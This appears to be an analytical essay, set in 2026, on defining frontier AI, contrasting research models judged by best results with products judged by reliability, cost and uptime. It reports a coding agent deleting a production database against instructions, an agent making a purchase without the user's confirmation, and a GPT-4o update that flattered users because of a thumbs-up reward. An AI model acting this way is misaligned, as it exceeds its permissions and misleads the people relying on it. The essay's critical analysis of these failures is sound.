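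People want the category for different purposes, so more disclosure wouldn't settle the status of Grok 4, Ergo or the drug-discovery system. An industry body looking for members with relevant experience has good reason to admit the developer of a model six months behind the best. A legislator needs a rule that companies can apply before training, and may accept that it will include a few outdated models. Someone worried about chemical weapons should care about the drug-discovery system whether or not anyone calls it a frontier model.

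An auditor with limited time might start with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra and leave Ergo for later. Brundage and colleagues allow for this by recommending a basic audit for frontier AI in general and a more thorough one for the companies closest to the state of the art. The exact position of the one-year line then matters less, since a model just inside it gets only the basic audit.

Researchers who compile statistics, such as Epoch, can rank a model by training compute only if they can estimate that compute. The leading American companies now disclose too little for such estimates, so a list of the largest training runs will increasingly omit the models that most people would name first.

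## Research-stage models and the case for counting the best result

The most capable model in the world may be one that only its developer can use. On one view, the lack of public access doesn't matter, because only the research frontier counts. Mathematics supports this view most clearly. Once somebody finds a proof, everyone can use the theorem, and the cost of finding the proof has no bearing on whether the theorem is true. Hacking is similar, since a model that finds one serious flaw in a thousand expensive attempts has still found it.

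The best results are also an early sign of what customers will be able to buy. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis is a more dramatic case. Proposed in 1859, it says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line, which tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had failed to prove it but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, an internal OpenAI model ruled out zeros in a quarter of the remaining region where they could have been off the line. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge,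 a mathematician at Anthropic, published a full proof that he had found with Claude.

Few people expected it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the forecast on the site Metaculus was 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He thinks the real expectation was somewhat earlier, because many forecasters don't keep their entries up to date. Both partial results were public by then, so people who followed the best results and took them seriously could have had a warning.

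A result can also help competitors that can't use the model that produced it. Alpöge's timeline of the proof starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends 41 days later.

### What laboratories want from a research-stage model

A laboratory uses a research-stage model to find out how capable the model is and to make discoveries with it. It accepts high costs and frequent failure in return for starting the next experiment quickly. In Claude's August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, all 650 ideas from the first round failed. The second round used about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model that each work on part of a task. Another Anthropic project, a search for cryptographic weaknesses with Claude Mythos Preview, used $100,000 worth of tokens (Willison, 2026). Few customers would pay for so many failed attempts, because they need a system that succeeds repeatedly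 on ordinary work.

Research teams can also let a model think for much longer than most users would wait. Members of the OpenAI team that prepared a model for olympiad mathematics told Scientific American that extending its thinking time to hours had produced surprising gains.

Researchers tend to publish results before polishing the presentation. When OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results in October, it promised better citations and clearer explanations in future releases. Alpöge published his proof as computer code with only a four-page note.

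### Why failure is cheap when a computer can check the answer

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, so if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem only one time in ten has a 99.5% chance of solving it at least once in fifty independent attempts.

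| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. If an attempt costs $20 and succeeds 1% of the time, a solution costs about $2,000 on average, which is very little for a problem that has been open for decades.

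In practice, attempts by the same model are rarely independent. They share the same training and weaknesses, so whatever makes one attempt fail may well make the others fail. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt on half of a set of problems and no chance on the other half. Its average success rate is 10%, but the chance that at least one of fifty attempts at a randomly chosen problem succeeds is only about 50%, because more attempts don't help with the second half. Varying the instructions or using different models can make the attempts less alike.

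The formula also gives only the chance that at least one attempt is correct, and someone still has to identify a correct one. With p = 0.1, fifty attempts produce about five correct answers and 45 wrong ones, so picking one at random gives a 10% chance of being right, the same as a single attempt. If the answer is a number, a vote among the attempts may help, because correct attempts agree and mistakes often don't. Proofs are harder to compare this way, since two correct proofs can look completely different.

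Harder problems need a stricter checker, and even a fairly good one may not be good enough, because more of the proofs it sees are wrong. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones. If 10% of all the proofs are correct (p = 0.1), about 69% of the accepted ones are correct. That share falls to about 17% if only 1% of all the proofs are correct (p = 0.01).

Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules, no matter how the author found the proof. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* distinguishes formal AI systems, which write proofs in a language like Lean, from informal ones, which write ordinary mathematical prose for human experts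 to check.

Human checking is slower and less certain. In February, several AI developers tried First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reported that DeepMind's research agent had solved six of the ten in the majority view of the experts, who disagreed about one of the six.

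### Four results from 2026

Three of the year's best-known mathematical results came from unreleased models. They include the Riemann proof and OpenAI's October results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems in the October results. OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

Google DeepMind followed on 2 December with a result about class groups, which measure how far a number system is from having only one way to factorise each number. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) explains that DeepMind proved one of a family of predictions made in the 1980s, that for a certain kind of number system, the average size of one part of the class group is exactly 2.

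The fourth result came from a model that had already been released. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three researchers credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month.

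| Result | Model | Human help | Checking | Disclosed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Research version of Claude, unreleased | Months of expert guidance | Lean, with several independent kernels | None |
| 372 open problems | Internal OpenAI model, unreleased | Usually a single prompt | Lean for 42% at first | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| One case of Cohen–Lenstra | Internal version of Gemini 4 | Guidance from a number theorist | Lean, code not yet public | None known |
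| Minimum spanning trees | GPT-6.2 Astra, released | "Minimal" for the ideas | The three authors | None known |

The Riemann proof is the most famous of the four, but it is hard to say how much credit the model deserves. Alpöge wrote that he had found a way to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and had guided Claude to the corresponding real one, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea and admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) concluded that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model.

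OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what a model can do without an expert beside it. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from one prompt to one agent. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the contrast between these results and Alpöge's months of repeated work with Claude. The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, the most impressive in the collection, was an exception. OpenAI said it did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours of compute.

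The spanning-tree result shows that a discovery made with a released product can belong to the research frontier. It also supports the idea that research results are an early sign of what released models will be able to do. In August, OpenAI's staff were using an unreleased model to solve old problems in theoretical computer science, and by late November outside researchers were solving such problems with a released model. Khanna, Putterman and Song still had to verify, simplify and clarify the model's output, which requires expertise in the field.

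### Hidden models and unreported failures

If the frontier is the best result anywhere, outsiders have to judge it without being able to use the model. This is less of a problem for a proof in Lean, because they can check the published code without the model. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the code on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and both Lean's own kernel and an independently written one accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after its release.

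DeepMind has also checked the main theorems of its papers in Lean, but Faisal (2026) found in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that the code was still unpublished on 5 December. Outsiders could read the two papers but couldn't yet repeat the computer check.

A correct proof still leaves a lot unknown about the model that found it. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how often the research version of Claude fails, or whether a less expert user would have got anywhere with it. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) criticizes Alpöge for not disclosing how much computing power he used. The title's claim is plausible, but it is a guess without that figure. OpenAI signs its mathematical papers as a company, so readers also can't tell which mathematicians, if any, worked on a particular proof.

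Unreported failures are a more general problem, because the best of many attempts looks better than a typical one. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, it estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 in total. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving. He read the figure as $2,000 for each problem, but his objection holds either way.

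OpenAI disclosed more in October, when *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that it was also publishing statistics on attempted problems, estimates of compute and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Leech and colleagues put the number of major open problems OpenAI had tried at about 4,000, so the model got a result on about 9% of them and a full solution on about 6%. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

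Counting the failures also raises the cost of each result. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro is worth $100 to $1,000. If the failed problems used as much compute as the successful ones, each result cost about eleven times that, or $1,100 to $11,000. This is still cheap for an open problem, but it differs from the figure in the announcement.

One success is enough to show that something is possible, and 3,600 failures don't make the other results less true. But predicting whether the model will solve the next problem requires knowing how often it failed, and there is no published count of failures for the Riemann proof.

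### Beyond answers that a computer can check

The strongest objection to this view is that success in mathematics may not predict success elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued after the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including some of the work of improving AI. The argument from repeated attempts supports him. A laboratory can check whether a program passes its tests or an exploit works, so it can easily discard thousands of failures and train the model on the successes.

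Many valuable tasks have no such test. A member of OpenAI's olympiad team told Scientific American that the tasks that matter for general intelligence would be more loosely specified and harder to judge. A company, for example, can't try fifty merger strategies and keep the one that worked. There is some evidence that even within science, skill at proving theorems may not carry over to judging what is feasible. When people wrote research reports with Claude Mythos 5.2, the reports scored poorly for feasibility. That exercise was small and used a different model from the one behind the Riemann proof, so it isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that can prove a great theorem also has good judgement in the laboratory.

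Even in mathematics, Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, but mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. According to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from end to end as of 22 November. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a "joke". Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

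The October result is further along. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had already worked through it. A mathematician who cares mainly about explanation could reasonably consider the Riemann hypothesis proved but the work on it unfinished.

### Who can work at this stage

Very few organisations can build a research-stage model of this kind. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, with universities, governments and joint projects producing the rest. Industry's share was nearly 90% in 2024 and 60% in 2023, according to the previous edition. The survey counts models rather than discoveries, so it understates what university researchers contribute.

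Much of that contribution now depends on a connection to a company. Alpöge was a junior fellow at Harvard before he joined Anthropic. Carlo Pagano, who guided DeepMind's agents, works at DeepMind and Concordia University in Canada. Gergely Bérczi of Aarhus University co-wrote the DeepMind paper on AlphaProof Nexus, a system that has solved open problems with computer-checked proofs. Mathematicians without such a connection can check published proofs, explain them, or work with released models, as Khanna, Putterman and Song did.

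Outside researchers may lose direct access to the strongest models. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. One proposal would still give outsiders some access through products for science, mathematics and other fields, but the companies would decide which problems those products covered.

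## Production-stage models and the case for counting dependable service

A hospital that wants a summary of each patient's notes before every appointment can't use a model that only its developer runs. It also needs thousands of good summaries delivered on time, so one brilliant summary wouldn't help much. Buyers like this have reason to call a system frontier only when people can depend on it, and by that standard the industry frontier is the only one that counts.

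The best argument for counting dependable service is that people have to check unreliable output. If a model gets seven summaries in ten right and nobody knows which seven, a doctor has to compare all ten with the notes, which may take as long as writing the summaries. A computer can sometimes check a mathematical proof quickly, but there is no comparable check for whether a summary has left out an important allergy. An unreliable ability is therefore much less useful than its average score suggests, and a weaker model whose failures are predictable may save more time.

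Mistakes do more harm when a system acts by itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and how OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The paper also cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, who named unreliability more often than any other concern about AI.

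### What customers have to rely on

Customers need a service that is fast enough as well as consistently successful. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 take 108 seconds to produce their first token. That delay hardly matters in an overnight coding job, but a caller to a helpline would hang up. Developers often sell speed as an extra. Anthropic, for example, offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

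Uptime is the share of time that a service works. An uptime of 99% allows more than three and a half days of failure a year, and 99.9% allows nearly nine hours. Legal trouble can also take a service down. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that government directives forced earlier Fable and Mythos models offline. Anthropic's product page still lists the notices that Fable 5 went offline and came back. The model was no less capable while it was offline, but customers who had built products on it could not use it.

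Stable versions matter because customers test a model on their own work before they trust it. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a better version of GPT-6 Sol only a week after the original. A company that had spent the week testing GPT-6 Sol on its own documents had reason to start again. A new version can also be better on average but worse at some tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on Artificial Analysis' main index but lost three on its index of coding agents, mostly because it omitted key facts more often on one of the tests.

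Security and safeguards sometimes conflict. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, which is awkward for a law firm that has promised its clients that suppliers will keep no copies. Anthropic lets eligible customers avoid this retention for now, and is preparing a system that monitors data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Customers who need all processing done in the United States can pay 10% more for it.

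Like Fable 5, Fable 5.2 redirects flagged requests to weaker models. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. A biologist asking harmless questions may get answers of uneven quality, depending on which questions the filter flags. Such customers can partly address this by going through Anthropic's verification programmes.

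### Ten tasks in a row

If a system completes each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it completes all k of them is

p^k

A system that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of completing ten tasks in a row.

| Success per task | 10 in a row | 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

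Raising a model's success rate from 90% to 99% adds nine points to its benchmark score, but it raises the chance of completing ten tasks in a row without a failure from about one in three to about nine in ten. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate lets the model complete runs about ten times as long with the same chance of success. In the laboratory, by contrast, one success in many attempts is enough.

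Two systems with the same average success rate can differ in usefulness, because their failures can be spread differently across tasks. Suppose system A succeeds 90% of the time on every kind of task, while system B always succeeds on nine kinds of task and always fails on the tenth. Both have a 35% chance of completing ten tasks picked at random. But if a customer picks one task at random and repeats it ten times, A has a 35% chance of succeeding every time and B has a 90% chance. The customer can also find out which kind of task B fails on, give that kind to a person, and rely on B for everything else, which isn't possible with A because it fails equally often on every kind.

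The formula holds only if nobody catches the failures. If a reviewer finds and fixes nine out of ten of A's mistakes, only 1% of the finished work is wrong, and a run of ten comes out right 90% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output, but unacceptable for work that nobody reviews. They think this helps explain why coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes.

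### Whether reliability has kept up with capability

Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton University that includes Arvind Narayanan, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, where an agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or pays refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

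The paper takes its idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divides it into four parts with twelve measures in all.

| Part | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times under the same conditions | Low for every model, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better |
| Robustness | Injected tool and login faults with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and reworded each instruction five ways | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
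| Predictability | Asked each agent how confident it was after it finished | Stated confidence now matches success rates better, but on GAIA agents have not become better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | The newest models broke far fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

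Reliability has not risen as fast as capability. Over 24 months of releases, models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The three companies' models had similar scores, so buyers couldn't get much better reliability by switching between them.

Part of this result may come from the way the team measures consistency. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always fails also scores 1. A model that used to fail a task every time and now completes it half the time therefore scores lower on consistency, although it is more useful. This could also help explain why small models score well, since some of their consistency may be consistent failure. Rabanser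 and colleagues suggest instead that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. The chance of five successes in a row is a better guide for a buyer, and in this example it would rise from zero to 3%.

The criticism doesn't apply to the sensitivity to rewording, which is a serious fault in a product for the public. An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" should also handle "end my plan". Still, two benchmarks cover few of the tasks that agents do, and the team ran each benchmark with only one set of agent software. The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it can't show whether this autumn's models follow the same pattern.

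### From research model to product

A developer that wants to sell a research-stage model first gives it more post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company did this for ChatGPT. Its teams tested many small training changes separately, then combined the promising ones into one updated model. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded answers for being correct, helpful, safe and popular with users, and the weight of each reward shaped the finished model's behavior. GPT-4o had five major updates of this kind in its first year. Extra post-training can also make a model more dependable. On Moonshot's own test of deliberately difficult prompts, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

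The developer also adds safeguards. A company that runs the model on its own computers can put filters around it, as Anthropic does with Fable. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filters out, so any protection has to be in the weights.

Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had noticed that the model got better at hacking with more post-training, and traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. Maier explains that Moonshot then compared versions on an in-house test. The test gives a model a program's source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

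Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills doubled its failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model is still very good at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of tasks. The new training raised the solve rate by about 57 points, to 90.5%, and the cuts removed about a sixth of that gain. Allowing three attempts per task is a fair test because an attacker needs only one to work.

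Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep open weights from pushing hacking ability beyond what already existed. It argued that defenders need good models too, for example to examine old code that rarely gets a security review. By Moonshot's own figures, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so attackers could already download something better. Outsiders can test the released weights but not the version Moonshot kept, and they can't tell from the 9.5 points whether ordinary coding suffered.

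Compression makes the model cheaper to run. Two methods are distillation into a smaller model and quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Kimi K3.1 Pro's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 8-bit precision. The weights would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each but take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits, so the model needs about half as many chips. Rounding the weights can reduce accuracy, so the developer should test the compressed version again rather than rely on the original's scores.

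Serving the model to many customers at once is a separate engineering problem. One important saving is caching, where the provider reuses its work on text the model has already read. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, but only $0.20 per million for cached ones. If an agent consults the same 100,000 tokens of code fifty times during a job, caching reduces the cost from $40 to about $2, apart from any surcharge for storing the text. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists separate prices for writing to the cache, which depend on whether it lasts five minutes or an hour.

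Developers usually widen access in stages. OpenAI runs its candidate models through automated tests, has experienced staff talk to them, and checks for dangerous abilities. It then gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users' reactions. After the full launch, the company monitors use and keeps the previous version ready in case it has to revert.

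### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI had to roll back an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached every user by Friday. The new version was sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of good advice. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it quickly reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

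OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

The update did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because the test results and user feedback were good. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the statistics look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to offer some updates to volunteers first.

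The programmer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's explanation to a good report on a system outage, "except here the incident in question was an AI personality bug" (Willison, 2025). The comparison is apt because the company handled the update much as an engineer handles a failed server. It spotted the fault, applied a temporary fix, restored the old version and changed the procedure. But restoring an old version doesn't remove the underlying tendency toward sycophancy. Fortune (2025) reported that experts thought fully dealing with it would take larger changes in how companies develop and train models.

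The rollback was possible only because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers. If Moonshot found a similar fault in Kimi K3.1 Pro, it could fix its own service and publish new weights, but everyone who had downloaded the old version could keep using it.

### What the best model is worth to a customer

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, which is close to what employers pay for. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's product page lists scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

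Despite this lead, Anthropic recommends that customers start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. This may be because the stronger model, Fable 5.2, has a large advantage on hard projects but little or none on routine ones. On the same page, Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, compared with 87.2% for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead on one of two measures of office work from the AA-Briefcase test.

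Whether the advantage is worth paying for depends on the cost of checking. Suppose an attempt costs $10 with Opus 5.5 and $25 with Fable 5.2, and reviewing each result takes $50 of a person's time. The cost of each good result is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

| Work | Model | Success rate | Cost per good result, no review | Cost per good result, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
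| Freelance project | Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | $47 | $282 |
| Freelance project | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $61 | $182 |
| Computer task | Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | $11 | $69 |
| Computer task | Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | $28 | $84 |

On freelance projects, Opus 5.5 is cheaper than Fable 5.2 only if the customer leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time, most of which is spent on rejected work. A customer who compares only the models' prices will therefore choose badly on these hard projects. Even Fable 5.2, the best model, fails more than half of them, so nobody can yet depend on it for this kind of work without a reviewer. On computer tasks, Fable 5.2 costs more whether or not the reviewer's time is counted.

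OpenAI divides its models in a similar way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. The price of a given level of ability falls quickly. These are Artificial Analysis' figures for late September, with each model's average cost per task on its main index:

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Points behind GPT-6 Astra | Cost per task |
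|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 0 | $3.26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | 1 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | 5 | $1.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | 6 | $1.99 |

By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Sol had matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship, at about 15% of its cost per task. Anthropic's models have followed a similar trend. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes Claude Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks.

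The list price per token is a poor guide to what a task will cost. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol have the same list price, yet the newer model costs nearly a third less per task. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but needed a third of the tokens for coding work, so a coding task cost about the same. On the broader index, token use fell too little to offset the higher price.

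A low cost per task can also be misleading because it leaves out the cost of errors. When GPT-6.2 Sol lacks the answer to a factual question, it guesses 55% of the time at its highest effort setting, and GPT-6.2 Astra guesses 59% of the time. A business that has to find and correct these guesses has to pay staff for that work.

### Research on what happens after release

If dependable service is what matters, researchers should put a good deal of effort into studying how AI behaves in use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Social Science Research Council, looked for such work in 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an AI model, the team picked out 1,178 papers on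 safety and reliability and sorted them by topic. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucinations and copyright.

Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with any of these. The companies' safety work increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives, since companies have little reason to publicise faults in their own products, and a preoccupation with catastrophic risks. They want companies to give outside researchers controlled access to records of how people use deployed systems.

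The breakdown by topic is less damning for the companies. After the team divided each paper among its authors' institutions, 24 of the companies' 1,527 papers were on accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, compared with 28 of the universities' 3,578. The companies' share was about twice as high on the problem that most directly affects dependability. They had only six papers on behaviour, including subjects such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none on addiction. The data end a month before OpenAI released the flattering update.

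The study can't show how much companies work on deployment, because it counts only published papers. A company can fix an unreliable product without publishing a paper about it, and the team left out system cards, where companies describe some of their testing. OpenAI, for example, already had researchers studying emotional reliance when it released the GPT-4o update, but had not yet made their work part of its launch checks. The keyword search would also miss a paper on deployment that used other words. The team didn't collect papers from Meta's own website, and the data end in March 2025. The study does support the narrower claim that outsiders could learn little from published research about how AI performs in use.

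### Whether this measures a market instead of a frontier

Critics can object that price and popularity do not measure how capable a model is. A company can win customers by selling its model below cost, building it into software that people already have, or advertising more than its rivals, and none of this makes the model more capable. If sales decided which models were at the frontier, a mediocre assistant installed on every office computer would qualify ahead of a far better one with few customers.

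A defender of the dependability view can reply that testers don't need sales figures to measure dependability. They can run a system many times on the same tasks, reword the instructions and break its tools, as the Princeton team did. On this view, the industry frontier is the hardest work that any available system can do at a required standard, such as 99 successes in 100 attempts. The GPT-4o case supports separating dependability from popularity, because the users who tried the update liked it even though it was a worse product.

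There is a different frontier for each level of reliability. Suppose one system completes 99% of hour-long tasks and 40% of day-long ones, while another completes 95% and 60%. A bank that needs 99% reliability on hour-long tasks should choose the first, while a programmer who can discard bad work may prefer the second for day-long tasks. Anyone who names a single leader is therefore assuming a particular level of reliability.

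The reply also works better for some requirements than others. Consistent success is a property of the system, so a capability test that ignores it is incomplete. Whether a price is acceptable depends partly on the buyer, since $3.26 a task is trivial to a law firm but too much for a company that sorts millions of emails. Price should therefore be reported alongside a measure of the frontier, so that buyers can apply their own limits. Uptime and legal permission are even further from what people usually mean by a frontier. If they were part of the definition, Fable 5 would have left the frontier when it went offline and rejoined when Anthropic restored access, even if nobody had changed the model.

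## How far research-stage models are ahead of released ones

The research frontier and the industry frontier may differ only by a delay of a few months, after which customers can use everything that private models can do. They are separate frontiers if some abilities never reach customers, or if private models pull further ahead with each generation. Release dates are the obvious evidence, but they are useful only if the model a company shows first is the one it later sells.

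### Previewed models and the versions customers received

The best-documented case is o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and published the scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days after those scores came out. ARC Prize tested the released version too and published its scores in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

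| Version of o3 | Inference compute | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Within a $10,000 limit | 75.7% |
| Preview | 172 times as much | 87.5% |
| Released | Low setting | 41% |
| Released | Medium setting | 53% |

Several things changed between the o3 model that OpenAI previewed and the seemingly much worse one it sold. The released o3 was a different model, which OpenAI had tuned for chat and other products, and it could take images as input. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released version directly on the puzzles. Customers also couldn't get as much inference compute as the preview had used.

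Compute explains some of the difference, but it is unclear how much. The preview gained about 12 points from 172 times the compute, and the released model gained 12 points from a single step up in effort. The fairest comparison would have been with the released model's high setting, which ARC Prize also tried. At that setting, the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, 82% of them correctly. Easier tasks tended to finish first, so 82% is probably higher than it would have scored on all 100. Counting every missing answer as a failure gives about 30%. The preview's 75.7% lies between the two, so the results don't show that OpenAI had kept a better model for itself.

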